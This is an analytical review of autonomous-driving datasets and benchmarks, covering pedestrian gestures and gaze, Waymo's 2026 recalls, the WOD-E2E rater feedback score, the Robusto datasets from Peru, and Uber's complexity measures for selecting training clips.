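The pedestrian stands still for the first five seconds. A dataset that stores people as boxes, as nuPlan does, would have nearly identical entries for seconds 1 and 4, although by then the pedestrian has gone from distracted to ready to cross.

The moment the pedestrian looks away matters most. A driver who took the first glance as proof of attention might have kept going at 30 km/h. If the pedestrian had then stepped out at second 3 without looking up, the car would have been 15 metres away. After one second of reaction time, the driver would have had less than 7 metres to stop, which takes hard braking of about 5.2 m/s². The driver who noticed the phone and began braking at second 2 can keep braking gently and still stop 6 metres short.

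The nod may have had no effect, because by second 3 the pedestrian can see that the car is slowing and might have crossed anyway. To find out which signal led the pedestrian to cross, researchers have to repeat the crossing with one signal changed.

Kondyli and Bhatt planned to recreate real traffic scenes in virtual reality and vary the signals between road users. In one of the real scenes, a cyclist drifts out of the lane, hears the car behind, checks for it and moves across in front of it. The cyclist and the driver never make eye contact, but each knows the other is there. In one virtual version, the cyclist gives a formal turn signal. In another, the driver honks and the cyclist gestures an apology.

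In another of their scenes, a pedestrian pushing a child's stroller makes eye contact with one driver at a zebra crossing, then notices a second driver who hasn't seen them. With both hands on the stroller, the pedestrian objects by stopping, extending a leg and frowning. A benchmark should test for more than hand gestures, because software that searched only for raised hands would miss this objection.

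By 2020 the researchers were analysing 20 real scenes covering 15 scenarios. They saw more implicit than explicit signals, and many of the explicit ones occurred in more hazardous situations. Much of the communication was through gaze, and a lack of coordinated gaze was related to hazardous scenes. The researchers chose the scenes for variety and hazard and published no counts, so these observations can't show how often each signal occurs in ordinary traffic.

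### Is motion enough?

There is a good case that a planner doesn't need gestures, gaze or similar signals, because people's movements already show what they will do. Explicit gestures are rare. Rezaei and Merat (2026) cite a figure of under 2% of pedestrians. Pedestrians also pay close attention to what vehicles do. *Interaction at Intersections*, Harkin's doctoral thesis on turning automated vehicles, reports that earlier research gives vehicle motion a crucial role, for example when a car slows to show that it is yielding.

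The observations by Kondyli and Bhatt also partly support the sceptic, since they found that implicit signals were more common than explicit ones. They add that explicit signals take more mental processing and occasionally lead to slower reactions. Software can also measure speed and position directly, without learning local customs.

But if "motion" means only the path of a person's body along the street, it leaves out most of what pedestrians do before they cross. Rezaei and Merat also cite a figure of about 90% of pedestrians giving some cue with their head or eyes. The objection is therefore much stronger against hand gestures than against gaze. The evidence on vehicle motion is also limited because, as Harkin notes, most of it comes from fairly simple manoeuvres.

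*Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues, 2025) examined gestures in naturalistic driving videos, selecting occasions when drivers yielded to pedestrians. Gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones, where rules determine who goes first. Drivers used gestures to settle the right of way efficiently, while pedestrians used them to thank drivers.

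A low average rate of gestures can therefore hide a higher rate in ambiguous situations, which matter most for a human-centred benchmark. But the finding about pedestrians partly supports the sceptical view. Pedestrians usually thank a driver after the driver has yielded, so a wave of thanks does little to help a planner predict whether they will cross. The gestures that settled right of way came from drivers, and a car with nobody at the wheel can't make them. The Boston results may therefore be more useful for working out which signals an ADS needs to send than which it needs to read.

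Şahin İppoliti and colleagues examined only cases in which the driver yielded, so they can't compare successful negotiations with failed ones. One could test the objection directly by training two versions of the same predictor, one on positions and speeds alone and the other on gaze and gestures as well, then comparing them on ambiguous crossings where the negotiation succeeded and where it failed.

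If an unsure vehicle stops to wait for a pedestrian, everyone may end up waiting for everyone else, as Bossen notes in a master's thesis on traffic gestures.

### What current datasets label

Two older datasets, JAAD (2017) and PIE (2019), made pedestrian intention a standard research problem. The labels in JAAD, short for "Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving", include whether a pedestrian is looking and whether they cross. PIE added people's judgements of whether a pedestrian wanted to cross. Both datasets go well beyond bounding boxes, but predicting a crossing is a different task from following an instruction, and a system that predicts every crossing correctly could still fail to interpret a police officer's raised palm.

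Newer work tests gesture recognition directly, often with vision-language models, which answer questions about images or video in words. *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (2025) used JAAD clips to examine why GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, misread pedestrians. The researchers reviewed the videos by hand, analysed the model's written reasoning, and traced its errors to the gesture's visibility, the pedestrian's behaviour, the context of the interaction and the surroundings. They suggest making gestures more noticeable and supporting them with other cues. Trained traffic officers might be able to do this, but a benchmark has to include the gestures the public already uses.

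In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested models that had no special training on gestures. They compared the models' captions with experts' captions, asked the models to classify gestures, and checked how well the models could reconstruct the sequence of poses. Some models could interpret some gestures, but none was accurate and robust enough to trust.

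*Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) describes the two datasets behind this work, one of acted traffic gestures and the other of instructive gestures filmed "in the wild". It concludes that interpreting gestures from vision alone is not yet reliable enough for safety-critical decisions, and that whistles, horns and sirens are also part of the message. But it draws on the same pilot work, so it provides little evidence of how newer models would perform.

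Rezaei and Merat got a more encouraging result with a specialised classifier, which sorted clips of real traffic into "stop", "go", "thank and greet" and "no gesture" with 87% accuracy. The classifier used 76 features calculated from the estimated positions of people's joints. Hand position and speed of movement were especially informative.

A gesture classifier that is right 87% of the time, both for pedestrians who gesture and for those who don't, would not be accurate enough on an ordinary street, where gestures are rare. If 20 of every 1,000 pedestrians gesture, it would correctly recognise about 17 of them but would also report gestures from about 127 of the other 980. Only about 12% of the gestures it reported would be real. A benchmark made up mostly of gestures would hide this problem, so benchmarks should also include plenty of people scratching their heads, hailing taxis and talking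 with their hands.

Broader driving benchmarks cover some related skills. VLADBench, from *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), has tasks on right of way and on recognising vulnerable road users, and it includes "malfunction" among its traffic light states. Recognising a broken light is useful, but the driver may then need to interpret an officer's hand signals.

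### When robotaxis misread people

In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, filed two recalls. Each appears to cover Waymo's whole US fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall concerns junctions where a person is directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall came after a collision in which a robotaxi had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November.

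Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car apparently recognised the signal but did not keep obeying it. Most human drivers would assume that an officer hidden by a passing bus still wants them to wait. The car could have passed a benchmark that only required it to name the gesture in a short clip.

The second case involved a traffic break, in which California Highway Patrol officers slow or hold traffic behind their patrol cars. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that a patrol car typically puts on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, reports that officers were clearing debris from the I-280 freeway when a robotaxi edged towards an opening near them and hesitated, and the officers closed the gap. Rivers adds that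 it briefly drove onto the shoulder. (Potter dates the event to Friday 6 November, but Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, puts it on Tuesday 10 November.)

This case also casts doubt on the claim that motion is enough. The officers signalled partly by how they drove, so the signal was visible in the positions and speeds of their cars. But from those alone, a traffic break would look much like slow traffic with a gap beside it. To respond correctly, a planner has to know what police mean when they drive that way. Hogan, too, was confused by a first traffic break, but slowed down and stayed behind the police.

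In the opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US road safety regulator, which was preparing new federal standards, warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Tsipursky also cites an insurance institute's finding that Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Both can be true, because a car can drive very well on ordinary streets and still fail when a person overrides the usual rules.

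Crash counts are a poor way to find these failures. Waymo's other recall covers robotaxis that entered closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury, so a benchmark that scored only collisions would not have detected them.

### What annotation must record

Annotators have to record more than the gesture's name to score a case like the hidden officer. The table uses an invented version in which an officer holds back a car at a green light for ten seconds, and a van hides the officer for three of those seconds.

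| What to record | In this case |
|---|---|
| Who is signalling, and with what authority | A police officer |
| Whom the signal is for | The ego vehicle, not the car in the next lane |
| What it means | Stop and wait |
| What it overrides | The green light |
| When the instruction applies | From 0 to 10 seconds, until the officer waves the car on |
| When the ego vehicle can see the officer | From 0 to 4 and from 7 to 10 seconds |
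| Which responses are acceptable | Staying behind the stop line |

Suppose two systems both recognise the raised hand in every frame where it is visible. One waits for ten seconds, and the other drives off after five, while the van is in the way. Both get 100% if the benchmark scores only gesture recognition, but the second fails if it scores whether the vehicle obeyed for as long as the instruction applied.

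Authority matters because, as Hogan points out, the person waving a car through a red light might not be a police officer. Informal signals need a list of acceptable responses too. When a pedestrian waves a car on, the driver may go or wait a moment longer, and a benchmark that accepts only one of these would penalise reasonable driving. Where annotators disagree about what someone meant, the dataset should record the disagreement, since a planner ought to be cautious in those cases.

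Gaze needs similar detail, and a dataset from outside driving offers a useful model. *A Naturalistic Embodied Human Multimodal Interaction Dataset* contains 27 acted scenes of everyday interaction, with frame-by-frame boxes around people and their body parts and labels for visual attention. It also includes eye-tracking data from 90 viewers, so researchers can compare what the people in a scene did with what observers looked at. A driving version would also need to record the vehicle's speed and braking, because these are signals to other road users.

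### What acting, dashcams and simulation lose

Acted scenes are easier to annotate because the director knows what each gesture was supposed to mean. They can also repeat rare events, such as an officer waving traffic through a red light, as often as a tester needs. But actors know that someone has to understand them, so they may face the camera and finish their gestures. A real pedestrian may only half-raise a hand holding a shopping bag.

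*Identifying hand gestures for pedestrian-driver communication* studied the gestures of 20 participants in virtual and real settings, then compared them with observations of actual traffic. A benchmark with acted scenes should include a similar comparison to check whether the acted gestures match those used in traffic.

Dashcam footage shows how people behave in real traffic, but those labelling it have to guess what the people in it meant. A camera that faces the road also doesn't record the driver's gestures or gaze. In the crossing described above, it would have recorded the pedestrian looking up but not the driver's nod.

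Camera footage may not show where the pedestrian was looking. With a camera 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, a face 16 centimetres wide is about 9 pixels wide at 30 metres, which is roughly how far away the car was when the pedestrian looked away. That may be enough to estimate which way the head is turned, but not where the eyes are pointing. Many "gaze" labels on distant pedestrians therefore probably describe head direction.

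Simulation lets researchers change a single signal and repeat the encounter. In the virtual-reality study that Kondyli and Bhatt describe, a participant interacts with a virtual agent while the researchers record eye movements, head rotation and acceleration. But participants may act more boldly because nobody can get hurt, and the agent behaves as its designers expected people to behave. If the designers programmed it to cross whenever a driver nods, a planner can pass the test by learning that rule, even if real pedestrians don't follow it. Simulators that replay recorded pedestrians can't test the exchange of signals, because the recorded pedestrians don't respond to the vehicle.

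A benchmark could use acted and simulated scenes for training and for rare events, and reserve some real footage for the final test. A system that does well on the acted scenes but badly on the real footage has probably learned patterns specific to acted gestures.

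## Variety of driving conditions: Waymo's rare-event dataset and Robusto-1 from Peru

A benchmark can use real footage of an officer waving traffic through a red light only if someone has filmed one, and random recording is a slow way to find such scenes. Suppose a certain kind of event appears in 3 of every 10,000 scenes. A randomly chosen scene lacks it with a probability of 0.9997, so the probability that 1,000 independently chosen scenes all lack it is

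0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

The sample therefore has no example of the event about 74% of the time. A developer needs nearly 10,000 scenes for a 95% chance of at least one, and one example is too few to test a system well. The same number of real clips is less likely to include the event, because clips from the same afternoon share their streets and weather.

Rare scenes can cause a far larger share of a planner's failures than their share of its driving suggests. If rare scenes make up 0.03% of its driving, and it fails in 1 of every 5 of them but only 1 of every 10,000 ordinary scenes, the rare scenes cause more than a third of its failures, even though its overall failure rate of 0.016% looks excellent.

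Developers can select rare scenes deliberately, but the benchmark then no longer reflects how often those scenes occur on the road. The same planner would fail 20% of a benchmark made up only of rare scenes. A regulator who wants to know how often the vehicle will fail on the road needs to know how often it will meet each kind of scene, as well as its benchmark score.

Developers also need to choose a dataset's locations and weather deliberately, because collecting more data under the same conditions does not add the missing ones. nuPlan excludes night driving and heavy rain, so a version ten times as large would still contain neither.

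### How Waymo found its rare scenes

Waymo built its WOD-E2E dataset by searching its own driving records. "E2E" stands for "end-to-end", which describes software that goes directly from camera images to a driving path. In a case study in *WOD-E2E*, the researchers started with 6,391,012 miles of driving. Automated searching cut this to 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of the result, which leaves roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the original. (According to Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the official page of a 2025 contest on the dataset, such events have a frequency below 0.003%, but the mileage supports the higher figure.)

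That 0.03% is the combined share of eleven categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, debris, special vehicles, manoeuvres on single-lane roads, manoeuvres on multi-lane roads, a hand-picked "spotlight" group, and "others". If all eleven were equally common, a random sample of 10,000 scenes would contain no examples of a given category about 76% of the time.

The search rules cover cases such as uniformed people directing traffic at roadworks, cyclists losing control and fires beside the road. For the spotlight group, the researchers used Google's Gemini model to look for unusual objects. The examples in Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* include a flock of birds, deer at night and a car driving against traffic at 70 mph.

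The rules rely on labels that Waymo's own software generated. If the software failed to detect a strange object, a rule about that object could not match it, so the search may miss some of the scenes that are hardest for the software. The human reviewers couldn't add the missing scenes, because they only removed scenes from the search results.

The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. That comes to about 22 hours, although the paper reports about 12, which is closer to the length of the training set alone. The planner receives images from eight cameras, the vehicle's recent movements and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It must predict the vehicle's path for the next five seconds.

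Even a dataset of this size has few examples of each combination of conditions. Eleven categories, five cities, four kinds of weather, and day or night make 440 combinations, so the test set would average about three segments for each.

The researchers also ranked datasets by rarity, much as Kondyli, Bhatt and Suchan hoped to rank them by complexity. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the front-camera footage from each test set and prompted it to score rarity from 0 to 100. WOD-E2E scored much higher than the other datasets, and the top tenth of its scenes averaged about 93. But the prompt defined rarity partly by complexity and risk, so the score mixes three properties. A clip also doesn't show how often its contents occur on real roads. The researchers had also used Gemini to help choose some of WOD-E2E's scenes, which may have favoured that dataset.

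### The rater feedback score, step by step

WOD-E2E's main measure, the rater feedback score, compares a planner's path with three alternatives that people have judged.

1. Trained raters watch the whole clip and choose the moment at which the vehicle has to make a decision.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths. Software narrows them to a varied selection, usually fewer than 12, and the raters pick three, at least one of which must be good driving.
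3. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters subtract 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. They can subtract more when a path has several faults.
4. The score compares the planner's position with each rated path after three and five seconds. At 11 m/s (40 km/h) or more, the tolerance at three seconds is 1 metre to either side and 4 metres ahead or behind. At five seconds it is 1.8 and 7.2 metres. These distances shrink at lower speeds, to half below 1.4 m/s.
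5. Inside the tolerance, the planner gets the rated path's full score. Outside it, the score decays exponentially, losing 90% when the error reaches twice the tolerance, but it can't fall below 4.
6. The final score is an average over both times and all eleven categories.

Suppose a scooter rider falls in front of a car travelling at 6.2 m/s (22 km/h). At that speed, the tolerances are three-quarters of full size. The raters give 9 to a path that passes the rider on the left, 7 to one that stops and 4 to one that passes too close. The planner also passes on the left, but more slowly than the path rated 9.

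| Time | Sideways error (tolerance) | Error ahead or behind (tolerance) | Larger error ÷ tolerance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.5 m (0.75 m) | 2 m (3 m) | 0.67 | 9 |
| 5 s | 0.5 m (1.35 m) | 7.02 m (5.4 m) | 1.3 | 9 × 0.1^0.3 = 4.5 |

The average is 6.8. The planner loses more than two points for being 7 metres behind the best path, even though staying back near a fallen rider may be sensible. *WOD-E2E* includes a real example, in which a planner lost points for driving much more slowly near a cyclist than the best-rated path did.

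The tolerance can also hide danger, because at 40 km/h a planner can pass a cyclist a metre closer than the best-rated path does and still get full marks. The deductions can also understate danger. Unless raters use their discretion, they take off 2 points for one safety fault, the same as for needless braking and inefficiency together.

Published descriptions differ on how to score a planner whose path is near two rated paths. The formula in *WOD-E2E* uses the higher score, while the contest page and *NTR* (2026) use the score of the closest path. A planner within tolerance of paths rated 9 and 4 would get 9 under the formula, but might get 4 under the closest-path rule.

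The minimum score of 4 makes bad driving look better than it is. In one example, the planner turned right when all three rated paths turned left, and it still scored 4. Because the usable range is 4 to 10, an average of 8 is about two-thirds of the way up, rather than four-fifths.

### Why one recorded path is a poor standard

Many open-loop tests use average distance error instead, usually measured from the recorded drive. Suppose a box is in the middle of the lane and the recorded driver steered 2 metres to the left of it. A planner that steers 2 metres to the right of the box will be 4 metres from the recorded path as it passes, but one that drives straight into the box will be only 2 metres away, so it gets the better score.

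WOD-E2E's secondary measure is distance error, measured from the highest-rated path. The paper reports only a weak positive correlation between its primary and secondary measures across 19 submissions. *DriveMA* (2026) gives both measures for several systems, six of which are shown here, ranked against one another.

| System | Rater feedback score (rank) | Average distance error over 5 s (rank) |
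|---|---|---|
| RAP | 8.043 (1) | 2.646 m (1) |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 (2) | 3.565 m (6) |
| UniPlan | 7.780 (3) | 2.986 m (5) |
| DiffusionLTF | 7.717 (4) | 2.891 m (3) |
| AutoVLA | 7.557 (5) | 2.958 m (4) |
| Swin-Trajectory | 7.543 (6) | 2.814 m (2) |

RAP leads on both measures, but the other five come out in almost the opposite order.

Because this disagreement doesn't show which measure is better, the supplement to *WOD-E2E* compares both with results from a simulator. The simulated vehicle followed each rated path while other road users reacted to it, and the researchers scored the outcome on collisions, leaving the road, progress and similar criteria. The path with the best rater feedback score also did best in the simulator 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path with the lowest distance error.

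That is good evidence that the raters' judgements correspond to consequences. It is weaker evidence for the tolerance and decay rules, because the vehicle followed paths that the raters had already scored, and a real planner's path usually falls between them. The researchers also argue that automatic measures work badly for hazards such as flocks of birds. If so, a simulator is least able to check the raters' judgements in the scenes where they are most needed.

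### The newest results

Waymo held no formal contest in 2026 but kept its leaderboards open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. The highest published score on the hidden test set is 8.135, reported in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). Seo and Joa added a controller to Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before choosing a path. The controller sets how strongly the reasoning influences the path. The next best scores in their comparison are 8.079 for DriveMA-4B, 8.046 for NTR and 8.043 for RAP. A newer system, *NativeDrive* (2026), scored 7.86, the best in its own comparison among methods that don't use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

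Progress has been slow since *Poutine* (2025) won the contest with 7.99. The gap between the top two systems is now 0.056 points. If scores for single scenes have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average over 1,505 scenes has a standard error of about 0.05. Both systems face the same scenes, so their comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests, but a different selection of rare events could still plausibly reverse their order.

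The leading systems may also be close to the level of the recorded driving. An early version of Poutine scored 8.12 on the validation set, nearly matching the recorded drives. Those drives, some of them by Waymo's own software, therefore also scored well below 10. A planner that scores higher than the recorded drive agrees with the raters more than the original driver did, but it may not drive better.

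Developers can also train directly for agreement with the raters. Poutine's final training stage used the score as the reward on fewer than 500 scenes with human ratings. Guan and colleagues warn that such training can overfit to a metric's thresholds. A planner might learn, for example, to stay just inside the tolerance.

### What human raters can and can't judge

Human judgement is valuable where fixed rules fail. A rule that penalises leaving the road would mark down a driver who goes onto the verge to avoid a crash, but a person can see why the driver did it. However, Guan and colleagues point out that the ratings depend on the instructions and on how the scenario is presented. Waymo told its raters to subtract points for overly conservative braking, and a pedestrians' association might have given its raters different instructions.

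The raters also watch the whole clip before scoring, so they can see how each path fits with what everyone else did next. If a child at the kerb stayed there, braking can look unnecessary, although it was reasonable when nobody knew what the child would do.

Like any open-loop test, this one doesn't simulate the consequences of following a path, and each path ends after five seconds. A path that squeezes in front of a van may look efficient only because the van happened to slow down in the recording.

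The choice of frame may also make the task easier, because raters were told to pick one in which the recorded vehicle had already begun to respond. The planner is given the vehicle's recent movements, so if the vehicle has started braking, the planner can continue to brake without having detected the hazard.

Rarity is also a poor measure of difficulty. A flock of birds is rare but may only require slowing down, while an unprotected left turn is common and can be hard. Difficulty varies even within WOD-E2E, where all six systems in the table above scored 0.6 to 1.3 points lower on the spotlight scenes than overall. Rarity alone doesn't explain this gap, since every category in the dataset is rare.

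Finally, WOD-E2E contains only what Waymo's vehicles encountered in the places where they drive. Most of the data comes from three cities. Some other cities appear only in the test set, which helps test whether a planner can cope with an unfamiliar place. But Waymo has hidden the cities' names, so regulators elsewhere can't easily tell how closely those cities' roads resemble their own.

### Robusto-1: the same streets seen by people and models

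Cusipuma, Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Robusto-1 Dataset*, looked for streets that AI models had probably not been trained on. They recorded 285 dashcam videos in three cities in Peru, where drivers contend with tuk-tuks, street dogs and unpaved roads. From these they released 200 five-second clips, labelled with details such as the weather, the road surface and pedestrians' behaviour.

To test understanding rather than driving, the researchers then showed seven further clips to nine Peruvian volunteers and six vision-language models and asked them 15 questions about each clip. To compare respondents, they converted every answer into numbers representing its meaning, measured how similar each respondent's answers were to one another, and correlated these patterns of similarity between respondents.

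| Type of question | Example | Agreement among people | Agreement among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the clip | What is the traffic like? | Intermediate | High |
| Ratings, counts and yes/no | How cluttered is the scene, from 1 to 10? | High | High |
| What-ifs | What would have had to happen for the driver to crash? | Almost none | High |

People's and models' answers were most alike on questions that asked for a rating, a count, or a yes or no, partly because those questions allow few answers. On the what-if questions, the models gave similar answers to one another, while people's answers differed from the models' and from each other's.

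The difference in agreement doesn't show that the what-if questions were hard for people and easy for models. There are many ways to crash on a busy street, so people can give different answers that are all correct. The models' answers may be similar because the models were trained on much the same internet data, which is the explanation Cusipuma and colleagues favour, and those answers could all be wrong.

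DeepSeek V3, one of the six models, could read text in images but could not process the street scenes themselves. In a preliminary check with artificial clips, it seemed to rely on hints in the file names, and its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers changed them. They flagged the problem but kept the model in the comparison. Llama 3.2 could process only three frames per clip, so it may have missed brief events that the volunteers saw.

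The follow-up *Robusto-2* (Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues, 2026) compared places more directly. It put 20 questions about each of 20 clips, half from Lima and half from New York, to ten students in each city and ten models. Students in the two cities gave similar answers, but the models' answers differed from theirs. Whether a clip came from Lima or New York made no clear difference.

A language model also judged how closely pairs of written answers agreed, on a scale from −2 to 2. Pairs of one human and one model answer averaged 0.22, but the average fell to almost exactly zero when the researchers excluded two models from the same family as the judge. This slight agreement may therefore have come largely from bias in the judge towards models from its own family.

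The finding of no difference between the cities is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose ten clips from each city, out of 200 in total, taking those on which the models disagreed most. They argue that this selection couldn't have hidden a difference between the cities, because they scored disagreement without considering where a clip came from. But if Lima has many more confusing scenes than New York, taking equal numbers removes that difference. Choosing by disagreement also leaves out scenes that all the models misread in the same way, which may be the most dangerous.

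Some of the questions have correct answers, such as how many pedestrians are present or what colour the light is. Cespedes and colleagues recognise that scoring these answers would show which clips people and models find hard. Waymo's method could also be used to test driving. If drivers from Lima and New York rated the same possible paths through the same clips, differences in their ratings would show how far good driving depends on local custom. Recruiting the raters would be slow, since Cespedes and colleagues needed about six months to recruit their ten New York students.

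## Uber's complexity measures for choosing data, and scores learned from human ratings

Test cars record far more driving than developers can afford to label. In *Diverse Complexity Measures for Dataset Curation in Self-driving*, Sadat, Segal and colleagues (2021) estimated that drawing boxes around the objects in one hour of camera footage could cost about $150,000. The researchers, who worked at Uber's self-driving division and the University of Toronto, used complexity to choose which recordings to label.

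One existing approach was active learning, in which developers label the recordings on which a trained model's predictions are most uncertain. Sadat and colleagues objected that recordings chosen this way suit one model doing one task, while developers keep changing their software. Their score doesn't depend on a model's uncertainty, but it does rely on a detailed map and on software that detects and tracks objects, so a pedestrian the software misses adds nothing to the score.

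### Adding up what a scene contains

The method scores clips of 25 seconds, or 250 frames. For each clip *s*, it calculates a list of measures, E(*s*), multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results:

g(*s*; *w*) = *w* · E(*s*) = *w*₁E₁(*s*) + *w*₂E₂(*s*) + …

The measures cover the road, the road users and the ego vehicle's own driving.

| Group | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Road | Bends, lanes that cross, large junctions, traffic lights and signs, cycle lanes, pedestrian crossings, hills |
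| Road users | Many moving or stationary objects, a mix of types, winding paths, varied speeds |
| Ego vehicle | Turns and lane changes, objects near its path, vehicles in conflicting lanes, leaving the lane to pass an obstacle |

For bends, the method adds the average curvature to the average rate at which the curvature changes. An S-bend therefore scores higher than a circle of similar tightness, which a driver can follow by holding the wheel still.

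The weights depend on the task. A clip of the ego vehicle waiting at a red light beside a busy junction is useful for training software to detect objects and predict their movements, but it has little value for training a planner because the vehicle is stationary. A clip with one or two vehicles in the ego vehicle's way at an otherwise empty junction is useful for training a planner but has little value for detection. Sadat and colleagues therefore used separate weights for detection and motion forecasting.

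The selection has two stages:

1. Rank the clips by their weighted score for each task. Take the highest, discard any clips that overlap with it, and repeat until that task's quota is full.
2. Find the clip that differs most from everything already chosen, add it, and repeat until the second quota is full.

The second stage compares clips by their individual measures, latitude and longitude instead of the weighted score. Suppose each clip has just two measures, traffic and bends, and the first stage has chosen clips at (8, 2) and (7, 3). Three clips remain, at (7, 2), (1, 9) and (0, 0). Their distances from the nearest chosen clip are 1, 8.5 and 7.6, so the second stage picks the farthest, the winding road at (1, 9). It picks the empty, straight road at (0, 0) next, although that is the least complex clip. This prevents the dataset from consisting entirely of busy junctions.

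To compare two clips, the method matches each frame in the candidate clip to the most similar frame in a chosen clip, then takes the largest difference between matched frames as the difference between the clips. One unusual frame is therefore enough to make a whole clip count as different.

### Ten road users, three scores

One of the measures rewards a mix of road users. With three types, its value for a single frame is

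(1 + cars) × (1 + pedestrians) × (1 + cyclists) ÷ total number of road users

and the clip's value is the average over its frames. The table shows three frames with ten road users each.

| Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 11 × 1 × 1 ÷ 10 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 × 2 × 2 ÷ 10 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 × 4 × 4 ÷ 10 | 8 |

Replacing two cars with a pedestrian and a cyclist more than triples the score. This suits a developer who needs more examples of cyclists, since cars greatly outnumber cyclists in most recordings.

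Despite its name, the "class diversity" measure also depends heavily on the number of road users. A scene with 40 cars, 30 pedestrians and 30 cyclists has the same mix as the last row, but its score is 394, about 49 times higher. A scene with only a hundred cars scores 1.01, slightly less than one with only ten cars.

The formula also doesn't account for what people are doing. A scene with four cars, three pedestrians and three cyclists scores 8 whether the pedestrians and cyclists are waiting at the kerb or crossing in front of the ego vehicle. Other measures in the sum can help distinguish these cases, because Sadat and colleagues count moving and stationary objects separately, with the boundary at 0.5 m/s. A group walking along the pavement may have the same number of people, speeds and straight paths as a group crossing the road, but the count of objects near the ego vehicle's path might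 still separate them. None of the measures includes gaze or gestures, so a pedestrian who waves the car on scores the same as one who is about to step out.

### What Uber gained by selecting complex clips

Sadat and colleagues tested their method on 140 hours of manual driving, or about 20,000 clips. After setting some aside for testing, they selected training sets of 1,000 and 3,000 clips using the complexity method, random sampling and active learning. They then trained five models on each set, two that only detected objects and three that also predicted movement.

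They report average improvements of 6.5% in perception and 6% in motion forecasting. Compared with active learning, detection improved by 6.3% to 7.8%, and forecasting errors fell by 4% to 10.3%. But the active-learning baseline was fairly weak, and did slightly worse than random sampling in detection. It trained a model once, on 250 random clips, and used that model's uncertainty to choose all the remaining clips, because repeated rounds would have taken too much computing.

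Detection scores also differ greatly between types of road user, which the average does not show. These are the scores with 1,000 training clips, averaged over the five models and measured on randomly chosen test clips. Higher is better.

| Road user | Random sampling | Active learning | Complexity method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0.756 | 0.730 | 0.745 |
| Cyclists | 0.202 | 0.170 | 0.277 |
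| Pedestrians | 0.671 | 0.695 | 0.702 |
| All | 0.543 | 0.532 | 0.575 |

Compared with random sampling, the complexity method improved cyclist detection by more than a third but made vehicle detection slightly worse. Better cyclist detection accounts for about four-fifths of the net gain. The method selected clips with many more cyclists, so a simpler rule, such as choosing clips with many cyclists, might have brought much of the benefit. A comparison with that rule would show how much the other measures contribute.

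The forecasting results support the objection to active learning. ILVM, the forecasting model that shared its core design with the active-learning baseline, sometimes did better when trained on the clips that baseline chose. But so did ESP, another forecasting model. With 3,000 training clips, ESP's predicted vehicle paths collided with one another about 30% more often when it was trained on the complexity method's clips than on active learning's.

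Sadat and colleagues used two test sets, an "Easy" one chosen at random and a "Hard" one chosen by complexity. Forecasting errors were larger on the Hard set in five of the six combinations of selection method and training-set size, but detection scores were slightly better on the Hard set in all six. This comparison is rough because detection scores depend partly on the mix of objects in a test set. A scene full of clearly visible people may make forecasting hard without making detection hard, so a benchmark's designers need to specify which task its complexity score is for.

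### Peak or average?

Many of Uber's measures average what happens over a clip. The motorway score that Ponn and colleagues developed in Munich instead takes the worst moment:

C = the largest value of *w* · *a*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ is the list of 13 attributes at moment *i*, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights are meant to add up to 1. The drone recorded 25 frames per second, so a typical vehicle's passage through the filmed section has about 340 moments, and the most complex moment determines the passage's score.

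The choice can reverse a ranking, as in these two invented scenarios, each lasting ten seconds:

| Scenario | Score at each moment | Average | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet road with a sudden merge | 0.3 for nine seconds, 0.8 for one | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Steady, heavy traffic | 0.5 throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The merge has a higher peak complexity than the heavy traffic but a lower average. The average also depends on where the clip starts and ends. Trimming the first scenario to two seconds around the merge raises its average to 0.55, above that of the heavy traffic.

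A peak doesn't have this problem as long as the clip includes the worst moment, but a tracking error in a single frame can determine the result. A peak helps testers find moments when a planner might crash, while an average better reflects how long a driver has to cope with heavy traffic. Publishing both would take almost no extra work.

### Where the weights come from

Both formulas need weights. Kondyli and colleagues left theirs to be set by later experiments, while Sadat and colleagues tuned theirs by trial and error. Trial and error is reasonable for choosing training data, because a developer can check whether the trained models improve. But weights that help Uber's models learn to detect cyclists don't necessarily reflect how difficult a scenario is for a person or for another company's planner.

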